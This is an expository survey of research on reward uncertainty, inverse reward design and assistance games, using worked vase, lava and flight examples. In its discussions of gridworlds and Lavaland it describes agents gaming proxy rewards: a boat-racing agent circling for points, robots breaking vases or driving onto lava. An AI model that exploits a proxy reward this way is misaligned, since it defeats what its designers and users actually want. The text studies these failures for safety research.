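# Cautious and option-preserving behavior from uncertainty about the reward

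## Agents that are unsure of their reward

An artificial agent has reward uncertainty when it has a goal to pursue but does not know exactly what the goal is. It has several candidate reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every situation, and it gives each candidate a probability. It has to act before it knows which one is right. Most planning theory instead assumes that a designer specifies one reward function and the agent looks for the behavior that collects the most reward. For about ten years, AI safety researchers have hoped that an agent with reward uncertainty would be more careful than one that takes its instructions literally. It might leave alone the things nobody mentioned and keep its options open until it knew more.

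A side effect is a change to the world that the stated task does not require. The usual example is a broken vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking it does not change the reward. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or scrape walls, and nobody can list every possible side effect in advance.

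### States, policies and rewards

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, and a reward function. It also needs either a fixed number of steps or a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

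Many reward functions in this literature are linear in features. A feature is some measurable aspect of what happens, such as the number of steps spent on grass. If φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for a course of events ξ, and w is a list of weights, then the reward is

r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ),

that is, each feature times its weight, added up. Suppose a robot on an errand can save time by cutting through a shelf, which destroys a vase. Two features are enough to describe the outcome: whether the robot took the shortcut, and whether the vase is gone. The shortcut has weight 2. The weight on the lost vase is 0 if the vase is junk and −10 if the human values it, so cutting through earns 2 in the first case and 2 − 10 = −8 in the second. All of the robot's uncertainty sits in one weight.

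The proxy reward is the reward function a designer writes down. The true reward captures what the human wants, and the agent cannot observe it directly. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates the gap with a coffee-making robot. Its owner writes a proxy reward that deals mainly with taste, cost and caffeine, and tests it only on legal purchases. Given a wider choice of suppliers, the robot has an incentive to cut costs by buying from black-market growers who damage the environment, because the proxy reward does not penalize this.

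*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds the same gap into a set of small test worlds. Each world has a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden "performance function" that measures what the designers wanted. Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, which with some tuning learned to collect the visible reward quite well. In the worlds where the two functions differed, both algorithms did badly on the hidden one. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm is designed to optimize anything but the reward it receives.

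### Evidence about the reward

An agent that takes the proxy reward as final has nothing to be unsure about. The alternative is to treat whatever people do, say or write down as evidence of what they want. The agent starts from a prior, which gives each candidate reward function a probability before any evidence comes in, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(reward | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | reward) × P(reward).

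The outcome is the reward posterior, the agent's probability distribution over possible reward functions after taking its evidence into account.

The first factor on the right requires a model of how people behave, given what they want. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) model the person as choosing from a set of options, where the probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows mistakes become rare. The model easily covers demonstrations and comparisons. It also covers spoken instructions, a hand that pushes the robot aside, a press of the off switch, and the proxy reward itself, once the modeler has decided which options the person was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues note that this decision carries some risk, because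 the robot never sees the options the person passed over, and a wrong guess about them can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

Suppose the robot in the shelf example initially assigns probability p = 0.1 to the human valuing the vase. It then sees the human, who faces the same payoffs, walk round the shelf. With β = 1, a human who thinks the vase is junk walks round with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, while one who values it almost always does. Bayes' rule raises p to about 0.48. With β = 0.1, human choices are close to random, so the same detour raises p only to about 0.15.

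So the same observation can leave one robot close to even odds and barely change another's beliefs, depending on what each assumes about people. Hadfield-Menell points out that an agent with unlimited data can learn how its environment works, but still cannot learn the goal without some assumption about how goals relate to behavior.

### Learning first, or learning while acting

In two-phase reward learning, the agent first learns a reward function and then optimizes it without learning more about it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game with a learning phase, in which human and robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. In their example, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes a much larger batch. The human's choice of items is the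 only evidence the robot gets about the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, follows the same order in its basic form. People judge the chatbot's answers, a reward model is trained to predict their judgments, and the chatbot is then trained to score well on the reward model. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, object that this doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals, and discourages it from asking clarifying questions or hedging its answers. The two-phase setup does still allow uncertainty, because the agent can carry a full reward posterior into the second phase, but it can't narrow that posterior there.

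In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and share one reward function, which depends on a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. The initial state of the world and the value of θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At every step, both choose an action and receive the same reward, and the robot can revise its beliefs about θ based on what the human did. Since the robot's reward is the human's actual reward, the robot gains by learning and the human gains by teaching, though neither aim is written into the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who call the model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a single-agent problem with a partly hidden state. The robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ, not the history that led to it.

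Such problems are computationally hard to solve, and for years the worked examples had around ten possible rewards or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled the approach up to a building game based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A simulated human building alone took about 200 block actions and finished 71% of the house. With their assistant, the human took 158 actions and the pair finished 80%. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. They also let the human's preferences change between rounds, whereas the original model holds θ fixed.

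### Three kinds of caution

"Cautious" can refer to at least three different behaviors in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

An agent may avoid situations unlike any its designer had in mind when writing the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who prepares her robot for grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava, for which her reward function gives no sensible value.

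An agent may avoid irreversible actions, which leave it unable to return to some earlier state. One of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds tests whether an agent does this. The agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and a box stands in the way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box somewhere it can't retrieve it from. On a longer route, it pushes the box sideways and could still push it back. The hidden score subtracts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner, but the agent sees only the points lost to the extra steps.

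An agent may also avoid actions that score well under only one of the rewards it considers possible. In the paperclip example, the robot can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of just one kind, and the reward is θ times the number of paperclips plus (1 − θ) times the number of staples. The even batch is worth 50 whatever θ is. The batch of 90 paperclips is worth 90θ, which ranges from 0 for someone who wants only staples to 90 for someone who wants only paperclips, so it beats the even batch only if θ is above 5/9. Similarly, in the Minecraft game, an assistant can help dig a foundation while knowing very little about the planned house, but it has to know quite specifically what the human wants to help with the final decorations.

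Lava is a poor test case for telling the three kinds of caution apart, because any of them could explain why Alice's robot steers around it. The robot has never encountered lava, it could not recover from driving into it, and driving through is a good idea only if lava is harmless.

Avoiding the unfamiliar, avoiding irreversible actions, and avoiding bets on a single reward are different behaviors, as an example shows. Suppose a robot has to fetch office supplies and does not know whether the office is short of paperclips or staples. The direct way to the storeroom crosses rubber matting, which the robot never encountered in testing. It can step back off at any time, and every reward function it considers possible favors the direct way. At the door, it must push a crate into a corner and cannot pull it out again. It did this constantly in testing, and none of its candidate reward functions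 gives any weight to where the crate is. Inside, it can load 90 boxes of paperclips or 50 boxes of each item. Loading is routine and reversible, but the load of 90 is better only if the office mostly needs paperclips. A robot that avoids the unfamiliar will balk only at the matting. One that avoids irreversible actions will leave the crate alone, and one that avoids betting on a single reward will take the mixed load.

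Only the bet on paperclips is defined in terms of the candidate rewards. Whether a floor is unfamiliar depends on the robot's past testing, and whether a crate can come out of a corner depends on the transition rule of the MDP. Anyone who claims that reward uncertainty makes an agent avoid the unfamiliar or the irreversible therefore has to explain why it would.

### The vase as a decision problem

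The robot at the shelf can cut through or go round. Let going round be worth 0. Suppose the robot can also wait, losing 0.2 in reward, and learn whether the vase matters before it chooses.

| Choice | Vase is junk (probability 1 − p) | Human values the vase (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through the shelf | 2 | −8 |
| Go round | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 1.8 | −0.2 |

The last row assumes that the robot acts on what it learns, cutting through if the vase turns out to be junk and going round otherwise. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) defines a formal version of this kind of waiting, a "delayed specification" assistance game, in which the agent learns the true reward after some time and can learn nothing about it before then.

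Cutting through is irreversible, and it does well under only one of the two possible rewards. The action is familiar, since the robot knows exactly what will happen to the vase, but the robot doesn't know how much weight to give the loss. To decide from the table, it needs a value for p and a rule for comparing rows that do well in different columns. The need for a rule is easy to overlook because averaging is such a natural default.

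The early proposals for cautious agents all combine uncertainty about the reward with something else. Amodei and colleagues suggested making the agent uncertain about its reward, but with a prior under which random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good. They reasoned that the world is already fairly good by human standards. For the robot at the shelf, such a prior means a higher p before it has any evidence about this particular vase. *Inverse Reward Design* infers a reward posterior from the proxy reward and then adds risk-averse planning, which chooses plans by how they do under unfavorable possible rewards and not by their average alone. The waiting option adds the prospect of learning. A side-effect penalty, a term subtracted from the task reward in proportion to the agent's impact on the world, could protect the vase without any uncertainty in the model.

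Without these additions, the example has only a robot that does not know whether the vase matters and a shortcut worth 2 if it doesn't. The central question is whether the robot spares the vase because of the uncertainty or because of something added to it.

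## Why uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious

An agent that maximizes expected reward and will learn nothing more about its reward behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of the mean reward, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. For the robot at the shelf, the lost vase has a weight of −10p in the mean reward, so the robot makes the same choices as one that knows the vase is worth 10p.

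### The equivalence and its premises

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved this for MDPs with finitely many states. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behavior, and Ramachandran and Amir wanted to know how an agent should act on the resulting posterior.

The proof is short. Fix a policy π, and let d(s) be the expected number of visits it makes to state s, with later visits discounted. Its expected total reward under a reward function R is

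V(π, R) = Σₛ d(s) R(s).

Now average over the possible reward functions. The visit counts depend on the policy and the transition rule but not on which reward is the true one, so they come out of the average:

E[V(π, R)] = Σₛ d(s) E[R(s)] = V(π, R̄),

where R̄ is the mean reward. The left side is the score that the uncertain agent gives the policy, and the right side is the score from an agent certain of R̄. The scores agree for every policy, so the two agents rank all policies in the same order. The spread of the possible rewards has dropped out.

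An agent that minimizes average regret is no more cautious than one that maximizes average reward. Regret is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward. The agent cannot affect how good that best policy is, so the same policies are optimal for both objectives.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to infinite state spaces, provided that rewards are bounded and that the agent either discounts later rewards or stops collecting them after a fixed number of steps. The paper's method trains a neural network on examples of behavior paired with known rewards. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, minimizing squared error makes the network's output converge to the mean reward given the behavior. This output is one number per state, with no measure of uncertainty, yet a risk-neutral planner does as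 well with it as with the full reward posterior.

The proof assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it ranks plans only by their average reward. It also assumes that the agent gets no further evidence about the reward. A policy that reacted to such evidence would visit different states depending on which reward was true, so d(s) could not be factored out of the average. Finally, the proof assumes that the possible rewards share a common scale, since otherwise their average has no definite meaning.

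### The vase without waiting

If the robot can't wait, cutting through is worth 2(1 − p) − 8p = 2 − 10p and going round is worth 0. At p = 0.1 the shortcut is worth 1, so the robot breaks the vase even though it is unsure whether the vase matters. Over ten errands, it expects to gain 2 nine times and lose 8 once. It spares the vase only if p is above 0.2. Of the two robots that watched the human take the detour, the one that reached p = 0.48 values the shortcut at −2.8 and goes round. The other reached p = 0.15 and still cuts through.

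A robot that averages over the possible rewards sometimes acts more cautiously than one that adopts the most probable reward. The best-guess robot takes the shortcut and breaks the vase until p reaches 0.5, whereas the averaging robot spares the vase once p exceeds 0.2. But at p = 0.3, the averaging robot spares it because the expected loss of 3 exceeds the shortcut's gain of 2, and a robot certain that the vase was worth 3 would do the same.

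There are three ways to get the robot to spare the vase at p = 0.1.

One way to make the agent cautious is to drop risk neutrality. A robot that judges each option by its worst possible reward compares −8 for the shortcut with 0 for going round, so it goes round at any p above zero. This works only if the agent becomes risk-averse rather than risk-seeking. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives two formulas that turn an uncertain reward into a single number for training a language model. In the pessimistic formula, an adversary can shift probability toward low rewards but incurs a penalty for doing so, and the result is never above the mean. The optimistic formula follows from a common Bayesian account of choice, and its result is never below the mean, so uncertainty about an answer makes it more attractive. For the shortcut, whose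 mean reward is 1, the pessimistic formula gives about −0.5 and the optimistic one about 1.5 when the constant that sets their strength is 5.

Another way to make the robot cautious is to let it learn the true reward later, which gives it a reason to keep the vase intact until then. This only helps if the robot learns the reward soon enough. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* shows that as the expected time until it learns the reward goes to infinity, the robot cannot do better than maximize the mean reward.

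The robot can also have evidence that people like things as they are, which raises p above 0.2. The prior that Amodei and colleagues suggested, under which random changes are probably bad, has this effect. The robot spares the vase because sparing it now has the higher mean reward. It would do the same if it were certain of that mean, so it would be misleading to credit the result to its uncertainty.

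### Symmetric priors and doing nothing

A robot that has no idea whether people want something changed will not necessarily leave it alone. Suppose the owner wants the vase either kept or broken, so that its loss has weight −10 or +10 with equal probability. The mean weight is 0, so the robot would be indifferent between breaking the vase and sparing it if the shortcut saved no time. Since the shortcut does save time, the robot takes it and breaks the vase. When the prior is symmetric around zero, side effects have an expected value of zero, so any small gain on the task is enough for the robot to accept them.

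Symmetric priors are a common default. When nothing else is known, Ramachandran and Amir suggest drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution, such as a uniform distribution between −Rmax and Rmax or a bell curve centered on zero. Before any evidence comes in, every state then has a mean reward of 0, and so does every policy. A robot that expects no later correction therefore has no reason to prefer standing still to wrecking the room. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* proves that, when rewards are independent and identically distributed, an agent that does expect a correction should care only about how well placed it will be to pursue the true reward afterwards.

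The lava example in *Inverse Reward Design* raises the same difficulty. Alice's training environment contains no lava, so her proxy reward is no evidence about whether lava is good or bad. If the robot's prior for the lava weight is symmetric around zero and independent of the other weights, the mean stays at zero, and a risk-neutral robot will drive across lava whenever that route is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in their appendix that maximizing expected reward would ignore the uncertainty they had worked to obtain, so they plan risk-aversely instead.

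Doing nothing is just another policy, with its own expected visits and mean reward. The value of 0 for going round is arbitrary, since adding 100 to every option under one of the possible rewards raises all the expected values equally and doesn't change the choice. Suppose the vase is already sliding off the shelf, and catching it lowers the robot's reward by 2. Doing nothing loses 10p on average, so the robot should step in if p is above 0.2. The threshold is the same as before, but here a robot that thinks the vase is unlikely to matter does nothing.

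### The scale of the possible rewards

Multiplying one of the possible rewards by a positive number can change the robot's choice, although adding a constant to it cannot. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines two reward functions as behaviorally equivalent if agents with those rewards act identically in every environment. Multiplying a reward by a positive number preserves this equivalence, since it only changes the units. An owner for whom cutting through is worth −40 acts like one for whom it is worth −8, as long as all the other rewards grow in proportion, but −40 lowers the robot's average more than −8 does. Going round is worth 0 in every row below.

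| Scale of the reward that values the vase | Cutting through if the vase is junk | Cutting through if the human values it | Robot cuts through if |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 2 | −8 | p < 0.20 |
| Five times larger | 2 | −40 | p < 0.05 |
| Five times smaller | 2 | −1.6 | p < 0.56 |

At p = 0.1, the robot breaks the vase on the original scale and spares it on the larger one, although observing a perfectly rational owner could never distinguish the two scales. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* points out more generally that a probability-weighted mixture of two utility functions has no fixed meaning when each function's units are arbitrary. Switching to regret does not help. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out that multiplying a reward by k also multiplies a policy's regret by k, and the true reward's scale is unknown at the start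 of inverse reinforcement learning.

None of this matters for an agent with a single candidate reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogs the changes to a reward that leave various kinds of behavior unchanged. An observer of optimal behavior can't tell which of the rewards that produce it is the true one, and a planner looking for an optimal policy doesn't need to know. This becomes a problem when the agent averages several rewards, because the average depends on the missing information.

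Human mistakes give some information about the scale of a person's rewards, but only if the observer knows how carefully that person chooses. In the choice model of Jeon and colleagues, the probability that a person chooses an option depends on β times its reward, where β measures this care. People with more at stake make fewer mistakes, so an observer who knows β can infer the scale from their error rate. Without knowing β, the observer can't distinguish strong preferences pursued carelessly from mild ones pursued carefully.

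The other approach is to impose a scale by rule. *MORAL* (2022), a method for combining several learned rewards, divides each reward by the size of the total that its own policy earns. This fails for the vase example as it stands, because the best policy for an owner who values the vase earns 0, and the method would divide by zero. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that the fairest way to treat candidate rewards equally is to give each the same variance across the options. With only two options, counted equally, this makes cutting through as good under one reward as it is bad under the other, so the threshold moves to p = 0.5 and the robot goes with whichever reward is more probable. The normalized rewards no longer reflect that the vase is worth more than the time saved, which was the robot's only reason to spare it at p = 0.3.

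*Best utility normalisation method to date?* considers dividing instead by the gap between the best policy and a random one, and raises the problem that the random policy is not well defined. In the vase example, the choice of random policy determines the threshold for p. If the random policy cuts through with probability z, the threshold is exactly z.

The original table avoids all this by assuming that the time saved is worth 2 to either kind of owner. This is a reasonable way to fix the units, but the threshold of 0.2 depends on this assumption about people.

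### Planning with the mean in practice

An agent that plans with the mean reward can still do much better than one that takes its instructions literally. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) addresses the difficulty of designing one reward function for several training environments, where fixing the robot's behavior in one often spoils it in another. The designer instead writes a separate proxy reward for each environment, and the method treats every proxy as evidence about a single true reward. Given a candidate for the true reward, a proxy is more probable if the behavior it produces in its own environment scores higher on that candidate. Multiplying these probabilities together with a prior gives the reward posterior, and the robot plans with its mean. Ratner and colleagues state explicitly that this disregards reward uncertainty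 during planning.

The two main user studies used participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In one, 30 people set reward weights with sliders for five grid worlds with different terrains. In the other, 60 people set them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone tried writing both separate rewards and a joint reward, and saw the path they were supposed to produce. That path came from a hidden true reward, so the researchers could measure regret in new environments. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing a joint one and led to 69.8% less regret, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

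Some of this gain comes from the posterior and some from the way the task was divided. To separate the two effects, Ratner and colleagues also treated the jointly written reward as evidence and planned with the mean of the resulting posterior. In the grid worlds, this method reduced regret compared with following the joint reward literally, but regret was still significantly lower with separately written rewards.

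Designing a separate reward for each environment helps because a design choice counts only where it affects the robot's behavior. If an environment has no vase, the vase slider does not affect the robot's path there, so the inference ignores its setting. Further grid-world experiments fit this explanation. Separate rewards had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains, and did about as well as a joint reward when it contained two or all five. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants were also copying a path they had been shown, which is easier than deciding what a robot should do.

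The method produces a more accurate mean. The studies did not compare it with risk-averse planning or test it on hazards the designers had left out. The arm avoids the vase because distance from the vase is one of its four features and participants gave that feature a weight. A second fragile object with no slider would not change the arm's reward.

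## Inferring the intended reward from the designed one

A reward function shows what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind, but is much weaker evidence of what she wanted in others. Inverse reward design (IRD) turns this observation into a rule for updating beliefs. Ratner and colleagues built on IRD but used only the mean of its posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced IRD, cared more about the posterior's spread, because they wanted a robot to rely on its reward function where the designer had tested it and to be uncertain, and therefore careful, elsewhere.

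### Reward design as a choice

Alice, the engineer from the lava example, has a true reward in mind and a world in which she expects her robot to work. She could write many different reward functions, and she picks one that makes the robot behave in a way she likes in that world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took this setup from Singh and others, who wanted to know which reward to give an agent of limited ability. In IRD, the designer is the one with limited ability, so she may choose badly. The robot sees the reward function she wrote and infers which true rewards would have made it a sensible choice.

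People do something similar in conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. In the same way, IRD interprets what Alice wrote by considering what else she could have written.

Inverse reinforcement learning makes the same kind of inference from behavior, but a reward function is often easier to provide than a demonstration. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, where nobody could demonstrate a task by setting the motor controls directly.

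### From the proxy to a posterior

IRD assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy reward if the behavior it produces in training scores well on her true reward. With w̃ for the proxy's weights, w* for the true weights and M̃ for the training environment, the model is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)]),

where the average is over the courses of events ξ that result when the robot follows w̃ in M̃. The number β works as in the choice model of Jeon and colleagues, and here it measures how good Alice is at designing rewards.

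The proxy's weights enter this formula only through the behavior they produce. If φ̃ is the list of average feature values for that behavior, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w),

where Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy Alice could have written. Without this division, a candidate reward that gives high numbers to all behavior would look probable no matter what she wrote. Dividing by Z̃(w) means that a candidate gains probability only if Alice's proxy does well on it compared with the alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, as a result, adding the same constants to the features everywhere in training leaves the posterior unchanged.

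Z̃(w) also makes the posterior hard to compute. To get each term of the sum, the robot has to plan with that proxy to see how it would behave, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Most applications of Bayes' rule have a constant that is the same for every hypothesis and can be ignored until the end, but Z̃(w) differs for each candidate w, so the robot cannot ignore it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies, plans once with each, and adds up only those terms. They found that including the candidate w itself among the proxies helped. Their likely explanation is that the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behavior scores higher on w than that of a robot maximizing w.

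The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over everything that could happen in the training environment:

Z(w) = (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β, summed over all courses of events ξ.

This gives the same posterior as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way of learning a reward from demonstrations. In effect, the robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, computes the average features φ̃ of the resulting behavior, and updates as if Alice had given it β demonstrations with those features. The number β is higher when the robot treats Alice as a more reliable designer.

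### The vase by hand

The shelf example is small enough to work through exactly. The true weights on the shortcut and the lost vase are (2, 0) if the designer thinks the vase is junk and (2, −10) if she values it. The robot starts with p = 0.1. Suppose the designer can write only one of these two reward functions, the robot takes the best route for whichever one it receives, and β = 1.

If the training room has a vase on the shelf, a robot following the proxy (2, −10) goes round the shelf, and one following (2, 0) goes through it. IRD treats a proxy that produces a detour as it would an observed detour, so a robot given (2, −10) raises p from 0.1 to 0.48, as it did after watching the human walk round the shelf. A robot given (2, 0) lowers p to about 0.00004.

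If the training room has no vase, both proxies send the robot through the shelf, a route worth 2 to either kind of designer. Each kind of designer is equally likely to write either proxy, so the robot learns nothing about the vase.

| Training room | p after receiving (2, 0) | p after receiving (2, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shelf | 0.00004 | 0.48 |
| No vase | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The pretended demonstrations give nearly the same answers as the exact formula here. With β = 3, a robot that trained with the vase and received the penalty reaches p = 0.978 by the formula and p = 0.985 if it pretends to have seen three detours.

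A robot that trained without the vase and treats the proxy (2, 0) as the true reward acts as though p were 0. IRD restores the robot's initial uncertainty, but at p = 0.1 this protects the vase only if the robot also plans risk-aversely.

IRD can also ignore a penalty that the designer added on purpose. Suppose she trains the robot in a room without vases but includes a penalty of 10 for breaking one, just in case. The robot still ends up at p = 0.1, as it would if she had left the penalty out. If it plans with the average reward, it breaks a vase that a robot following her literally would have spared. This follows directly from the model, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that two rewards that produce similar behavior in training should count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. The obvious fix is to treat the room with vases that she imagined as part of the training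 environment, but then somebody has to tell the robot what she imagined.

### Missing features and matched features

The same reasoning applies to lava. If the training environment has no lava, the lava count is zero for any behavior, so the lava weight multiplies zero in the numerator and in every term of Z̃(w). The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on the lava weight. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior, however skilled Alice is and however large β is.

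Features that always occur together cause a different problem. Suppose two sensors each report whether a cell is the target. They always agree in training, so only the sum of their weights affects the robot's behavior there. If Alice puts a weight of 1 on the first sensor and 0 on the second, the robot can learn that the weights add up to about 1, but it can't tell (1, 0) from (0, 1) or (½, ½).

Suppose the robot considers these three sets of weights equally probable and finds a cell that only the first sensor reports as a target. The cell is worth 1, 0 or ½, depending on which weights are right, so its average value is ½. A second cell, which both sensors report as a target, is worth 1 under all three. If reaching the second cell subtracts 0.6 more from the reward than reaching the first, its net value is 0.4, and a robot that maximizes the average goes to the first cell. A robot that plans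 for the worst case compares 0.4 with 0 and goes to the second.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this setup as a model of reward hacking, in which an agent collects a lot of reward in a way its designer did not want. They mention a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in place collecting points and never finished the race. Earning points may go along with winning in every case the designer checks, but the agent may later find a way to earn points without winning.

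### Lavaland

The experiments take place in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The true reward favors reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass and lava. Training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. They compared a robot that followed the proxy literally with IRD robots that used either approximation of Z̃(w) and planned for the worst case among rewards sampled from the posterior.

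Two versions of Lavaland give the robot a ready-made indicator for each kind of terrain. In the version that tests for side effects, one indicator is for lava, which was absent from training. In the reward-hacking version, the robot has two sensors with three indicators each. The sensors agree throughout training, but one registers lava as the target and the other registers it as grass. In both versions, the researchers picked the proxy at random.

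The other two versions are more realistic because they have no lava indicator. The robot sees 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer wants to give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and has forgotten that lava exists. In one version, she uses 1,000 examples of the three terrains she knows to fit a linear formula that predicts these values from the raw numbers. In the other, she trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and gives each label its value.

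IRD reduced both side effects and reward hacking in the versions with indicators, and the results were similar with raw numbers. Many sets of weights fit the three safe terrains about equally well but give different rewards for lava, whose readings follow a different pattern. Planning for the worst case among these weights keeps the robot off lava, even though neither the designer nor the robot has a concept of it.

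All the methods did worse with the classifier. It must label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one of them as a target. The IRD robots also had a harder inference problem, because they had to infer a linear reward to explain behavior that depended on the nonlinear labeling step.

The Lavaland experiment shows that IRD and worst-case planning work together in a small world, but not how much each contributes. The literal robot used neither, and the comparison did not include a robot that averaged over the IRD posterior. The experiment also did not involve human designers.

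Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged several limits of the method. The robot avoids good surprises along with bad ones, so it would steer around a giant pot of gold just as it steers around lava. The prior must also give some weight to a reward close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue color values, probably no linear reward would describe what Alice wants, and IRD could not be expected to work well. The model of her mistakes is simple and leaves out systematic biases. The inference also requires the robot to solve planning problems exactly, which is feasible in a small grid but a bottleneck in anything complex.

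### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the key to using the posterior would be asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea. In its example, Alice sets up a program to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward penalizes only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. But she forgot to penalize overnight flights, so next time the program buys one because it is cheap.

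With IRD alone, the program would not have known what to do about overnight flights. Her final reward is evidence that the $7 flight is the best on the list, but it reveals little about how she would rank the rest. The active version instead has her choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight, and she picks the first. The program can now infer that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

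The program chooses its questions to maximize the expected information gain,

H[answer] − E(H[answer | true reward]),

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first term favors questions whose answers the program can't predict. The second removes the part of that unpredictability that would remain even if the program knew the true reward, because Alice herself finds the options hard to tell apart. Short menus also get round the problem with Z̃(w), which now has only as many terms as there are options on the menu.

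Mindermann and colleagues tested this on a choice among 100 flights, each with 20 features, and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects to approach or avoid, measuring regret in 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen short menus led to lower regret than full IRD after as few as five questions. Full IRD did better on the first question because a choice from every possible proxy carries more information, but repeating the question added little information about the behavior Alice considered second-best. Choosing the questions for their information gain substantially improved the results.

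They also tried true rewards that depended on combinations of features, while still asking only about linear rewards. The method worked well as long as its set of possible rewards included nonlinear ones. When that set was wrongly limited to linear rewards, its uncertainty became quite low but its regret was still high.

These results come from a simulated Alice, who followed exactly the choice model that the program assumed, with the same β of 0.5. A real person would not match the model so closely. The method also plans with the mean of the posterior, so it gains from more accurate beliefs and not from caution. It does not solve the lava problem. As Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge, if a feature is absent from the training environment, no menu of rewards can produce behavior there that reveals the feature's weight.

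*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addressed this by having the robot keep asking questions after deployment. The robot collects the environments it meets into batches. For each batch, it selects questions, which a person answers separately for each environment, and it carries the updated posterior over to the next batch. Meanwhile, the robot uses risk-averse planning.

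In 12 × 12 grid worlds, the version with a single training environment came close to optimal after about 50 answers but never fully identified the true reward. The batch version identified it after 30 answers with five environments per batch and five questions for each. It needed only 15 when there were more batches with one question each, and 10 when each batch had ten environments. Spreading questions across many environments works better because different environments reveal different aspects of a reward function. This advantage disappeared when Liampas tried using one overall answer per batch, because the posterior then failed to converge on any reward.

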